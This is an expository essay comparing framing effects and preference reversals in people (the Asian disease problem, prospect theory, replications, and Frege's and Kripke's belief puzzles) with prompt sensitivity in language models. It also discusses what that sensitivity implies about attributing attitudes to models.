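# Framing effects and preference reversals in people, and prompt sensitivity in language models

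## Framing, prompt sensitivity and the attribution of attitudes

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice that comes from redescribing the same options or outcomes. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes a lung-cancer study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation. Of those who read how many patients in every hundred would be alive after treatment, after one year and after five years, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same statistics as numbers of deaths.

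Large language models, programs that write text by predicting how a passage continues, also give different answers to reworded questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, which of two crashes a self-driving car with failed brakes should choose. When they changed only the option labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", 53% of the model's answers changed.

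In the cancer study, the framing effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Most readers will still think that the respondents had preferences, if unsteady ones. A few psychologists are more sceptical. In *The Construction of Preference*, a review of such findings, Slovic asked of these preferences, "in what sense do they exist?" Such scepticism is much more common about language models. According to *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a Scimex notice on the self-driving-car study, Oh and Demberg think that earlier research treated chatbots as having moral values like humans, whereas the chatbots' behaviour is fundamentally different.

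Whether models have attitudes is disputed. In philosophy, an attitude is a belief, preference or similar mental state directed at a content, such as believing that a treaty was signed. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT knows, believes and desires things and is an agent "on par with humans" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the forecasts of any next-word predictor must be incoherent, so a clever bettor could always exploit them. The evidence on how coherent models are in practice is mixed, and the Llama 2 result is old. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of output or decision.

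### Two principles of invariance

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of options should lead to the same choice. A shopper who buys mince labelled "80% lean" should also buy it labelled "20% fat". Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. They hold that the person should make the same choice even without reflecting.

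Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking. Someone who would rather have the bicycle than the scooter, for example, should also ask a higher price for the bicycle. Slovic points out that a person's preferences can't count as maximizing utility unless both principles hold. A utility function gives each option a single number, so it can't represent a ranking that changes with the wording or the question.

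Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, by how hard each is to give up. Other theorists had already dropped some of these assumptions to fit how people choose, but everyone kept invariance, which is so basic that it is an unstated assumption in most models.

Breaking it can also cost money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people chose the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second, and 73% made both choices. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether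 they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined options, everyone picked the better one.

A person could satisfy description invariance by translating every description into a standard form before evaluating it, for instance by turning all death rates into survival rates, or by ranking options by their average payoff, which doesn't depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people don't automatically standardize descriptions when they choose, although they do automatically standardize what they see and hear. For example, a white plate looks round and white even from an angle in dim light, and listeners soon forget whether a sentence was active or passive.

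Researchers apply the same standard to language models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, assumes that a perfect model of the world would respond identically to logically equivalent phrasings.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4, the same prompt will produce both answers over repeated runs.

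A setting called temperature controls how much those runs vary. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Lower temperatures make the most probable token even more likely. At 0.6, the setting in the self-driving-car study, a 60/40 split becomes about 66/34, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that temperature 0 gives the most repeatable answers but may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use the models.

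Above temperature 0, some answers change between runs even when the wording stays the same. If a model picks one option with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and at most 50%, when $p$ is 0.5. Oh and Demberg expect a robust model to change 0% of its answers, which is too strict at temperature 0.6. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 20% of its answers after the relabelling, and repeated sampling alone could account for much of that. It cannot account for rates well above 50%, such as the 78% of answers that changed in Mistral 7B when the two crashes traded places, so the change in the prompt must have systematically pushed those answers from one option to the other.

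The cleaner method is to compare the disagreement between wordings with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this for models advising on high-stakes decisions, and found that switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32% of cases, well above the rate for repeated runs.

Temperature 0 creates the opposite distortion by making a small effect look large. A rewording that moves the probabilities of two answers from 51/49 to 49/51 has hardly affected the model, but it flips the answer every time.

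Each answer depends on the text in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account. This includes the model's own earlier replies in the same conversation, so later answers may agree with the first one just because it is in the context window. A new conversation includes nothing from earlier ones unless a memory feature adds it, so an experimenter can put two versions of a question to the same model in separate conversations without the first affecting the second.

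### Five ways to change a question

Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's answers when someone alters the prompt in a way meant to leave the question the same. Some researchers use the term more widely. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) it covers any response to the prompt, including the proper response to new data, and the paper treats separately the case in which a model shifts its estimate of how hospital mergers affect prices because the user has stated a preference. On the narrower meaning, experimenters make five kinds of change:

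- A format change alters layout, punctuation, option labels or option order and leaves the words' meaning untouched: "Case 1" becomes "(A)".
- A paraphrase puts the same content in other words. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whom or what models protect first, "lead the dog under an awning first" becomes "guide the dog beneath an awning first".
- A redescription of outcomes states the same results from the other side: 90 of 100 patients live, or 10 of 100 die. The Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, is the best-known example.
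- A change of response mode asks for the preference by another route: choose between two gambles, or name the lowest price at which you would sell each.
- Added irrelevant content leaves the question alone and puts something beside it. *Value Leakage* (2026) kept an estimation question fixed and added a note that one side of a bet on the answer led to a good cause and the other to a bad one.

Procedure invariance covers changes in response mode, while description invariance covers redescriptions of outcomes. Description invariance also covers paraphrases and format changes, such as replacing "(A)" with "Case 1", although researchers would not normally think to test adults on such a format change. Added content doesn't fit neatly under either principle because it introduces a new fact, which the experimenter has to argue is irrelevant to the answer.

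The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Oh and Demberg replaced "Respond with one word only" with "Can you respond with one word only?", which changes the punctuation but also turns an instruction into a question. With the "Case" labels, that edit changed 69% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Paraphrases can also change a prompt's emphasis. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* addressed this by discarding any rewrite that either of two judges rejected, and found no statistically reliable shift in four models on the remaining 262 prompts.

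### Measuring the size of a change

The simplest measure of a framing effect is the percentage choosing an option under one wording minus the percentage choosing it under the other. For the cancer study, this gap is 44 − 18, or 26 points. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports gaps in the same form. With no information cards to consult, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 38% under loss wording, a gap of 62 points.

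Ratings and prices need a different measure, because they come on scales of different lengths. The standardized effect size $d$ is the difference between the average answers under the two wordings, divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

A $d$ of 0.5 means that the wording moved the average by half a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. To pool choices with ratings, reviewers can convert choices into an approximate $d$ by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by $\sqrt{3}/\pi$. In the cancer study, the odds of preferring radiation were 0.22 under survival wording and 0.79 under mortality wording, a ratio of about 3.6, which gives a $d$ of roughly 0.7.

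Neither measure transfers well from people to models. The conversion fails when a model picks the same option in every run, as GPT-4.1 did under gain wording, because the odds are then infinite. Ratings also cause problems because models often give nearly the same rating each time. Suppose a rewording moves people's average from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, and moves a model's from 5.0 to 5.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $d$ is 0.5 for the people and 2 for the model, even though the people's average moved ten times as far. Lin gives the example of a statistically significant shift in a model's moral ratings when all its answers lie within 0.3 points of each other.

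Studies of models often report the share of individual answers that changed, which differs from the gap. If half the answers move from A to B and the other half from B to A, every answer has changed but the gap is zero. The 53% for Llama 2 7B and the 32% in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* are such shares, so they aren't directly comparable to the 26-point gap in the cancer study.

### Why instability counts against attitudes

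The usual case against attributing attitudes to models starts from the fact that people cite beliefs and preferences to explain and predict what someone does across many situations. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* accordingly requires that a belief occur across domains, fit with the system's other beliefs and guide its output. On the interpretationist view, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes from Goldstein and Lederman, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If a model spares the pedestrians when the options are labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" but the passengers when they are labeled "(A)" and "(B)", no preference about pedestrians predicts both answers, but the labels do. Lin adds that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, so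 answers this unstable could not establish a preference even if the model had one.

The parity argument replies that a test of attitudes which people fail cannot serve to deny attitudes to language models. It has three premises:

1. People's judgments and choices violate description invariance and procedure invariance.
2. People have beliefs and preferences all the same.
3. If someone can fail a test of attitudes and still have attitudes, then a language model's failing that test does not show that it lacks them.

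Violations of invariance therefore do not, by themselves, show that language models lack beliefs and preferences, though this argument gives no positive reason to think that they have any.

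## When two descriptions count as equivalent for a believer

Description invariance applies only to equivalent descriptions, but a reader may not know that two descriptions are equivalent. Philosophers of language have studied such cases since the 1890s, and most accept that a rational person can believe something under one description and deny it under another, which looks like what choice theorists forbid.

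### One object, two names

Greek astronomers called a bright light in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, before they knew that both were Venus. Unlike the trivial "Hesperus is Hesperus", the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports a discovery. Gottlob Frege, who made an example of this kind famous in 1892, concluded that a name has a sense, which is a way of presenting an object, in addition to the object it refers to. An astronomer who had not heard of the discovery could believe that Hesperus is a planet and deny that Phosphorus is. "Believes that" therefore creates an opaque context, a position in a sentence where replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true sentence false. The astronomer hasn't reasoned badly, since he could not have discovered by thought alone that the two lights were one planet.

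In 1956 W. V. Quine described Ralph, who has several times seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and thinks the man is a spy. Ralph has also once seen, at the beach, a grey-haired man whom he regards as a pillar of the community and would never suspect. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt, though Ralph does not know it. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy depends on how the question is read. If it asks which sentences Ralph would accept, the answer changes with the description of Ortcutt. It can also ask whom Ralph's attitudes are about, and in that sense he both suspects and trusts Ortcutt. Quine's distinction between these readings lets us report both attitudes without accusing Ralph of contradicting himself. An employer who asked Ralph about hiring "the man in the brown hat" and then about "the man from the beach" would get opposite advice, even if Ralph believed throughout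 that nobody should hire spies.

Saul Kripke made the problem harder in 1979 with the case of Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French, reads about London and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to a shabby part of London, learns English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", without realising that he lives in the city he read about. Kripke relies on two principles: people believe what they sincerely and reflectively assent to, and a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not. Even if Pierre is an excellent logician, he can't discover the contradiction by logic alone, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

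A popular response, according to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, is that people do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. David Lewis gave a different answer, which *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* summarises. He accepted both reports of Pierre's beliefs as true, but denied that Pierre believes the proposition expressed by either "London is pretty" or "London is not pretty". On his view, the words in a true report of a belief may not give its exact content.

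Kripke's other case uses a single name in a single language. Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". He later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski and assumes this is someone else. Since he thinks politicians are unmusical, he accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the statesman were the same man, so a believer can fail to see that two sentences are about the same thing even when both use the same word for it.

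Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Framing-Effects*, treats framing effects as intensional too, meaning that they depend on how someone describes a thing and not just on which thing it is. The comparison with Ralph is imperfect because he doesn't know that he has seen the same man twice, whereas the physicians in the lung-cancer study knew that patients who don't survive die.

### Five strengths of equivalence

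These cases differ in how much a person would have to find out to see that two descriptions are equivalent. From the weakest equivalence to the strongest:

1. **Same reference.** "The man in the brown hat" and "the man from the beach" happen to pick out one person. Only observation can reveal this, so a rational person can take different attitudes to the two.
2. **Necessary equivalence.** "There is water in the glass" and "there is H₂O in the glass" are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Chemists had to discover this, so someone who knows no chemistry can rationally believe only the first. On Kripke's account of names, Hesperus and Phosphorus belong here too.
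3. **Logical or arithmetical equivalence.** Reasoning alone is enough to establish it, but the reasoning may be very long. Any two mathematical truths are equivalent in this sense, including "7 + 5 = 12" and Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. It is rational to believe the first and doubt the second. Someone who accepts that exactly 7 of a dozen eggs are brown, but denies that 5 are some other colour, has simply made a mistake.
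4. **Synonymy.** "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub. Kripke points out that someone could learn each word separately, by looking at plants, and still wonder whether furze is gorse. A person who knows that the words are synonyms has no such excuse.
5. **Mere format.** "Case 1" and "(A)" can label the same option. There is nothing to discover here, so apart from misreading or a confusion like Peter's, a rational person has no reason to treat the two differently.

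Framing effects can occur even where the equivalence is easy to see. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) reject the usual excuses for physicians who favour surgery with a 90% survival rate but not surgery with a 10% mortality rate. Neither fact takes more observation to establish than the other, the arithmetic is trivial, and both sentences are easy to read. The physicians also have all the concepts they need, unlike King William III, who could believe that England could avoid war but could have no belief about avoiding nuclear war because he had no concept of it. Berto and Özgün suggest that the physicians don't think about death when they read about survival, although they know how the two are related.

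### From "200 saved" to "400 die"

In the Asian disease problem, 600 people will die if nobody acts. One programme has a certain result. The other is a gamble, with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Some people read that the first programme will save 200 people, and others read that 400 people will die under it. Deriving the second description from the first takes four premises:

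1. Exactly 600 people are at risk.
2. The programme will save exactly 200 of them.
3. A person at risk will die if and only if the programme does not save them.
4. 600 − 200 = 400.

The two descriptions are therefore arithmetically equivalent only given some facts from the story, so they are not synonymous. For example, if a ship carrying 600 passengers sinks and one lifeboat saves 200 of them, other lifeboats may save the rest.

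The second premise is the least secure, because some readers take "200" to mean "at least 200". For them, the first wording means that 200 or more people will live, while the second means that 400 or more will die, so 200 or fewer will live. The gamble saves 200 people on average under either wording. A reader who wants to save as many people as possible should then choose the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second, which is the standard framing effect. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes a 2014 experiment by David Mandel in which people who read the numbers as minimums showed this effect and people who read them as exact did not. The 2018 study therefore included the word "exactly" in its question about a failing $600 investment. Participants could "keep exactly one-third ($200)" of it or, in the other wording,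 "lose exactly two-thirds ($400)".

### Why choice theorists insist on invariance

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, used a term from logic, extensionality, for description invariance. For instance, if a shopper's income and all prices double, she can afford exactly the same goods, so she should buy the same ones. Tversky and Kahneman argue that a change of wording gives no reason to change a choice if the outcomes stay the same. The results of an operation, for example, don't depend on which statistics the surgeon quoted to the patient. They conclude that a theory of how people should choose cannot permit violations of invariance, but that a theory of how people actually choose has to take these violations into account.

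Their principle does not count against Ralph or Pierre, because it covers only equivalences that a person would see on reflection, and Ralph could never work out by reflection alone that he had seen the same man twice. Most readers of the disease problem would see on reflection that 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, if they read the numbers as exact.

The paired decisions about gains and losses, in which most people picked the worse combination, show how easily people miss an equivalence. Taken separately, both popular choices are defensible. The sure gain of $240 is worth $10 less on average than a 25% chance of $1,000, which is a modest price for certainty, and 84% of people took it. A sure loss of $750 costs the same on average as a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% preferred to gamble. The trouble appears when the two decisions are added together:

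| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | $240 − $0 = +$240 | $240 − $1,000 = −$760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | $1,000 − $750 = +$250 | $0 − $750 = −$750 |

People who chose the first combination gave up $10 to avoid one gamble and then took another with the same spread between its outcomes, so they ended up with just as much risk. Only 3% chose the second combination, although the instructions encouraged people to consider the decisions together. Results were similar when Tversky and Kahneman cut the stakes to one-fiftieth and let one participant in ten play for real money. Of 126 people, 60% chose the worse combination and 6% chose the better one.

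People can miss that two descriptions are equivalent even when they answer both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 72 physicians to choose between two treatments for a tumour that would otherwise kill the patient within a month. In the first version, the patient had a 20% chance of living another 30 years with the first treatment and a 25% chance of living another 18 years with the second. In the second version, the tumour had a 25% chance of being treatable. If it was, the first treatment had an 80% chance of success and the second was certain to succeed. Since 25% of 80% is 20%, the two versions give the same probabilities. Yet 68% of the physicians chose the first treatment in the first version and only 32% did in the second. Tversky and Kahneman think that people ignore the possibility of an untreatable tumour, because the choice makes no difference there, and then see the second treatment as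 certain to work.

### Can a framing effect be rational?

Some philosophers reject invariance as a requirement of rationality. Frederic Schick argues that beliefs and desires don't fully explain what people do, because their actions also depend on how they understand their options. One of his examples is George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War about an enemy soldier who ran past holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists. He knew the man was both a fascist and a fellow human being, but he saw him as a fellow human being and didn't fire. On Schick's view, someone can rationally value the same act differently under two such understandings.

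José Luis Bermúdez developed this defence in *Frame It Again* (2020) and in a 2022 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. His best-known example is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty as a subject than murder the king, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez argues that these preferences can be rational, because each description draws attention to a real reason, loyalty in one case and ambition in the other. He also thinks people can use frames deliberately to resist temptation, a use that Tversky and Kahneman had noted in 1981.

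Bermúdez defends only some framing effects. He thinks the wording of the disease problem merely primes people to avoid or seek risk. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, would extend the defence to many of the classic experiments because morally valid reasons may explain why people's judgments shift.

Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds Bermúdez's case unconvincing and complains that Bermúdez barely discusses whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, people who respond differently to them may just be responding to different information. That is a serious problem for many experiments, but it doesn't refute the Macbeth example, because Macbeth knows that "bravely taking the throne" and "murdering the king" are the same act in his situation, even though the phrases differ in meaning.

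Other commentators ask whether people choose their frames rationally. Someone may reason well from a description and still have a poor reason for relying on it, especially if a salesman supplied it and they didn't think of another.

Macbeth also has to act, and he can't take the throne while sparing the king. Suppose he would pay a little to switch from doing his duty to bravely taking the throne and then, on remembering that this means murder, pay a little more to switch back. He would end up where he started, but with less money. Theorists use this "money pump" argument against anyone whose preferences are circular. Bermúdez's best reply is that a careful person should look at an act under several descriptions, because one may leave out a reason that another includes. This is a good argument for considering both descriptions before deciding, but not for letting the decision depend on which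 one came last. It seems more accurate to say that Macbeth has competing reasons and hasn't made up his mind than that he has two opposite preferences, both rational.

### Models of choice and belief that include frames

In the standard theory, what a person chooses depends only on the menu of options, $A$. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame, $f$, so that the choice is $c(A, f)$. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as which option is the default. The options that a person would choose under at least one frame are

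$$C(A) = \{x : c(A, f) = x \text{ for some frame } f\}$$

Salant and Rubinstein identify conditions under which such choices reflect a consistent ranking, meaning that an option belongs to $C(A)$ if and only if nothing else on the menu ranks above it. Suppose a customer keeps her default phone tariff unless another is cheaper and also offers more data. Tariff X costs $10 for 5 GB, Y costs $15 for 10 GB, and Z costs $20 for 8 GB. She keeps X or Y if it is the default, but switches to Y if the default is Z. Her choice depends on the frame, yet she consistently ranks Y above Z. The default only settles the choice between X and Y, which her ranking leaves open. People can therefore violate invariance and still have real, if incomplete, preferences. But the ranking doesn't show which default leads to which choice, which a phone company would also want to know.

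Berto and Özgün model belief instead of choice. Standard logics of belief treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Since "the survival rate is 90%" and "the mortality rate is 10%" are true in the same worlds, these logics imply that nobody could believe one without believing the other. Berto and Özgün also give each proposition a topic, and they distinguish active beliefs, which a person currently has in working memory, from passive beliefs, which stay in long-term memory. A physician can then actively believe something about survival while all her beliefs about mortality remain passive.

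In this logic, "and", "or" and "not" add no topic of their own. Someone who actively believes that John is tall and handsome also actively believes that he is handsome and tall. Berto and Özgün accept that order sometimes matters, as when a shopper buys the first satisfactory item in a long list of search results. They think logics that represent the sentences themselves handle such cases better. Their treatment of "not" suggests that changing "200 will be saved" to "400 will not be saved" should matter less than changing it to "400 will die", because only "400 will die" introduces death as a topic.

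### Missing an equivalence and disregarding it

People can violate invariance in two ways. They can miss an equivalence, as Ralph does because he lacks information. Most people missed one in the paired decisions because they didn't add up the outcomes. People can also recognise an equivalence and disregard it, as Macbeth does.

Someone who misses an equivalence can still have a firm preference about outcomes. The people who chose the worse combination, for example, presumably wanted more money all along. Such a preference is harder to reconcile with disregarding an equivalence, because the person knows that the outcomes are the same and still ranks them differently.

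According to Tversky and Kahneman, people normally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, and reconsider when they discover that their preferences do. Comparing the two versions shows them which choice to give up in the paired decisions, but not in the disease problem. Someone can accept that saving 200 people and letting 400 die are the same outcome, and still not know whether to take the gamble. She still respects the equivalence as long as she is looking for one answer to both versions.

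An experimenter who wants to show that someone disregards an equivalence must first establish that the person has recognised it. Different answers from two groups don't establish this if each group saw only one wording. Different answers from a language model in two separate conversations don't establish it either, because each context window contained only one wording.

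## The Asian disease problem and its replications

The best-known evidence that people violate description invariance comes from an experiment in which nobody saw both descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in class. Every student read that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, which would probably kill 600 people, and that the estimates for two rival programmes were exact. The programmes themselves came in one of two wordings:

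| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | one-third probability that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds that no one will: 28% |
| Losses (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% | one-third probability that nobody will die, two-thirds that 600 people will: 78% |

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and expected utility theory allows a person to choose either, as long as the wording doesn't change the choice. But the share choosing the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower under the loss wording than under the gain wording. Tversky and Kahneman showed each participant only one version of the question (a between-subject design), so they could compare groups but not one person's answers to both versions.

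Tversky and Kahneman saw the same pattern among university faculty and physicians. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) quotes Kahneman recalling that Tversky also tried the problem on public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned how inconsistent their answers had been.

### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their 1979 description of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, rather than as final states, such as how many of the 600 are alive at the end. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 die, so 200 survivors are a gain of 200. "Die" suggests one at which everybody lives, so the same result is a loss of 400.

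Experience can set a reference point too. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment by Marsh and Kacelnik in which starlings got used to receiving either one or seven food pellets for pecking a key. The birds then chose between a reliable four pellets and a gamble that paid two or six with equal probability. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings' choices differed much as people's do. This supports the idea of a reference point, but it isn't a violation of description invariance because the birds weren't given descriptions of the options.

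The second part of the theory is a value function, $v$, which turns a gain or loss into subjective value. It gets flatter further from the reference point: the difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and winning $120, and the same goes for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles for money. With their median estimates, it is

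$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, because people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. The 1992 formula is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain, for example, gets a weight of about 13%. Certainty gets a weight of 1.

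Each option in the disease problem has only one outcome that differs from zero, so its value is just $w(p) \times v(x)$:

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | $200^{0.88} \approx 106$ | $0.336 \times 600^{0.88} \approx 94$ |
| Losses | $-2.25 \times 400^{0.88} \approx -439$ | $0.564 \times (-2.25) \times 600^{0.88} \approx -353$ |

The certain programme has the higher value under the gain wording and the gamble has the higher value under the loss wording, which matches the pattern of choices in the experiment. Someone with exactly these parameters would value the gamble the same as saving 174 people for certain under the gain wording, and the same as 313 certain deaths, or 287 survivors, under the loss wording.

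The preference for the certain gain comes from the curve of the value function, because a one-third chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.336, close to its actual probability. Under the loss wording, the curve alone would put the gamble at −418, only slightly better than the certain loss at −439. Most of the gamble's advantage comes from weighting a two-thirds chance as if it were 56%. Loss aversion doesn't affect either preference in this calculation, though explanations of the disease problem often mention it. Its coefficient of 2.25 multiplies both options under the loss wording, so changing it to 1 or 5 would not change their ranking.

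Taken literally, the calculation implies that everyone with these parameters should choose the certain gain and the risky loss. In the experiment, 28% of one group and 22% of the other chose differently. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that the theory describes some individuals badly. Kühberger objects that the theory also doesn't specify how much error to expect. A share of 75% can differ significantly from the 50% that he takes as the rival prediction, but it also differs significantly from the 100% that prospect theory implies, so a researcher who starts by assuming either theory will seem to refute it.

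This is a fair complaint about how researchers test prospect theory, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against invariance. Expected utility theory requires the same split under both wordings, so the relevant test compares the two groups with each other. As Kühberger notes, the split doesn't have to be even, because a person may have good reasons to like or dislike risk.

### How large the effect is in later studies

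In 1998 Kühberger pooled more than 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of $d = 0.31$, which is small to medium by convention. Many of the tasks differed considerably from the disease problem. In a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like it, he and his colleagues found that 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points, or a $d$ of about 0.5.

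The average effect in published studies is usually too high, because studies without a significant result often stay unpublished. When Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the 1998 analysis in 2018 with a correction for this bias, the estimate rose to 0.52. Kühberger calls this surprising and concludes that framing research has no publication bias. That conclusion is too strong, because some correction methods use only significant results, which come disproportionately from tasks with large effects if the true effect varies between tasks.

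Studies that report every result avoid the problem. In the Many Labs project, published as *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tried to replicate 13 psychological findings in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They fixed the main analyses in advance and pooled data from all the sites. For the disease problem, they dropped the word "Asian" and replaced "the United States" with the participants' own country.

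Among the 6,271 people who answered it, $d$ was 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. On the same scale, Klein and colleagues put the 1981 result at 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.37. The original effect was therefore nearly twice as large as the replication, and sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. (Gaines reads the replication's interval as 53% to 67% of the original effect, but the figures are values of $d$.)

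The effect was significant in the expected direction in 31 of the 36 samples and significant in the opposite direction in none. The five nonsignificant results are unsurprising, because many of the samples had only 80 to 100 people, and with 80 people a true effect of this size would fail to reach significance about one time in four. Estimates varied between samples no more than expected by chance, and the effect did not differ detectably between laboratory and online samples, or between samples from the United States and elsewhere.

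All 36 samples answered the same question about 600 people, so their consistent results may not extend to other versions of the problem. Monin and Oppenheimer, in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2014), urged researchers to use several versions of a story, since a single one can give an unrealistic estimate of the effect. DeKay and colleagues did this in a 2022 study that Kühberger describes. They varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), how much of it, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout of the page. In some versions the "certain" option was slightly risky, and in others the two options had different average outcomes. The effect persisted across almost all of these changes, with an average gap of about 26 points.

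The largest data set comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed answers to a variation of the disease problem from 102,830 people in 49 countries, collected by an international survey consortium called COVIDiSTRESS. They found the effect in every country. More collectivist societies had somewhat smaller effects on some of the analyses, and people in them were less likely to choose the safe option under either wording. The overall effect was 0.612 on a scale called Cohen's $h$, which measures the difference between two percentages after a transformation:

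$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

If the two percentages are equally far above and below 50%, an $h$ of 0.612 corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points. A similar conversion for Many Labs gives about 28 points.

| Evidence | Size | Gap in choices of the certain option |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | 307 people | 50 points |
| Meta-analysis of similar problems (1999) | more than 40 studies | 22 points |
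| Klein and colleagues | 6,271 people | about 28 points (converted from $d$) |
| Varied stories and numbers (2022) | one large experiment | about 26 points |
| Im and Chen | 102,830 people | about 30 points (converted from $h$) |

These estimates are close to one another and well below the 1981 figure. A gap of 20 to 30 points is therefore a better benchmark than 50 for comparing another group, or a language model, with people in general.

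### A replication that failed during the pandemic

Gaines expected that people living through a pandemic would take the choice more seriously. In September and October 2020 he put a version of the problem to 1,000 Americans in the Cooperative Election Study, a large online survey. Respondents imagined that they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where lifting all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week. They chose between two ways of loosening the restrictions without lifting them all. One was the usual gamble. For the other, one group read that it "would save 200 of those 600 people", another that it "would result in 400 deaths", and a third read both numbers.

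The certain option was about 5 points more popular under the gain wording than under the loss wording, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.23$). With about 330 people per wording, the margin of error on the gap was roughly 8 points either way. A study of this size can easily miss a 5-point effect but not a 28-point one, so the result is hard to reconcile with the Many Labs estimate. Oddly, the certain option was most popular among those who read both numbers.

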